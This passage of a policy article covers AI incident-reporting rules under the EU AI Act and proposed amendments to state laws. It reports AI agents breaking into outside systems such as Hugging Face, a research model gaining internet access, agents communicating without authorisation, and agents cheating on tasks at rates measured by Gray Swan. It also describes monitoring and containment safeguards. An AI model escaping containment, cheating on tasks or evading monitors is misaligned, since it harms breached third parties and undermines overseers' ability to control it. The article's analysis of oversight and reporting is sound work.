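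This explanation does not cover training or staff use, which are not designed to provoke misbehaviour but which the Act may also exempt. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run, before the evaluation that led to the breach. The model for long tasks misbehaved while staff were using it for work.

The record also depends on what people notice and publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 serious incidents happen in tests and 20 happen among customers, and that developers detect and disclose half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. Testing would then account for ten of the twelve known incidents, or 83 per cent, but only half of all incidents. The bias could also run the other way, since customers complain and journalists investigate, while a company can keep a failed test to itself. The cases that became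 public mostly involved systems belonging to outsiders, which made them harder to hide.

Misbehaviour that stays inside a company is less visible. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one case, but it shows that a company's published account can give outsiders too favourable an impression, even when the company has invited a review.

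Defence is a larger blind spot. If an intelligence service's AI agent got into the wrong network, the service might have good reasons never to admit it. The table includes no military cases, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how often they happen.

Models that the law covers also misbehave. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The EU's exemption for testing before release does not cover a model already on sale, and the stage at which each model was tested cannot explain such large differences between them.

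Cheating on a task is much less serious than breaking into a company, though, and Gray Swan's results also come from tests. They show that some models still have misaligned tendencies after release, but they don't measure how much harm customers suffer. On balance, the serious known cases cluster in exempted or disputed uses, and OpenAI's measurements give a plausible reason why. But public evidence doesn't show whether misbehaviour itself is more common in those uses.

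### Proposals and new rules

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose several amendments to the state laws. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody had been hurt. For other events, the duty to report would depend on how much the government could learn from them, so it might cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and security failures. Agencies could adjust the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered, and could investigate serious incidents themselves.

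They would pair this wider duty with a lighter procedure. A developer could put most incidents in a periodic report. If an emergency needed a faster warning, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details once the danger had passed. They also want officials to share what they learn, including with other countries, and note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements.

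Küsters suggests that the European Commission explain how developers should report serious incidents in tests before release, either in the Code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate channel. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A separate channel could avoid the argument over Article 2(8) if developers used it voluntarily. Guidance would have a weaker legal basis, because it cannot create a duty that the Act excludes. MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act itself needs updating.

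In August, OpenAI changed its own rules to require monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm. In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

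OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further safeguards. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access despite the summer's changes.

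The November rules also require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The EU AI Act's coverage is least clear when a model moves to staff use, so OpenAI now treats this step as a separate risk, although European lawmakers barely addressed it. But OpenAI wrote these rules and can change them, and they do not bind its competitors.

### Whether wider duties would discourage testing

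Developers might test less if they had to report every failed test to a regulator. A company that runs difficult tests finds more bad behaviour than one that runs easy tests, so it would file more reports and look more dangerous. It might respond by testing with safeguards on, which would improve the results but hide what the model could do without them. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise against running tests that are likely to find failures.

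The volume of reports could also be a problem. A developer that tests an agent 10,000 times will see about 410 cases of cheating if the agent cheats in 4.1 per cent of runs, and about 6,280 if it cheats in 62.8 per cent. Regulators could not read so many reports carefully, and most would describe an agent taking a shortcut in an invented task.

These are good objections to a duty to report all misbehaviour, but weaker objections to a narrower duty. Lawmakers could require a report whenever a model reaches systems its developer did not mean it to reach, even if this happens in a test and does no harm. That would cover the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases and probably the German wiki, but not an agent that cheats inside a closed environment. Developers would still have a reason to run hard tests, and they would have a stronger reason to contain them.

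Such a rule would still depend on developers noticing the escape, and some might prefer not to look. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies are already discouraged from volunteering information, because those that do attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. They suggest letting developers combine incidents into anonymous reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem first. Anonymous reports would suit minor incidents better than a break-in at another company, because the victim needs to know which developer to contact.
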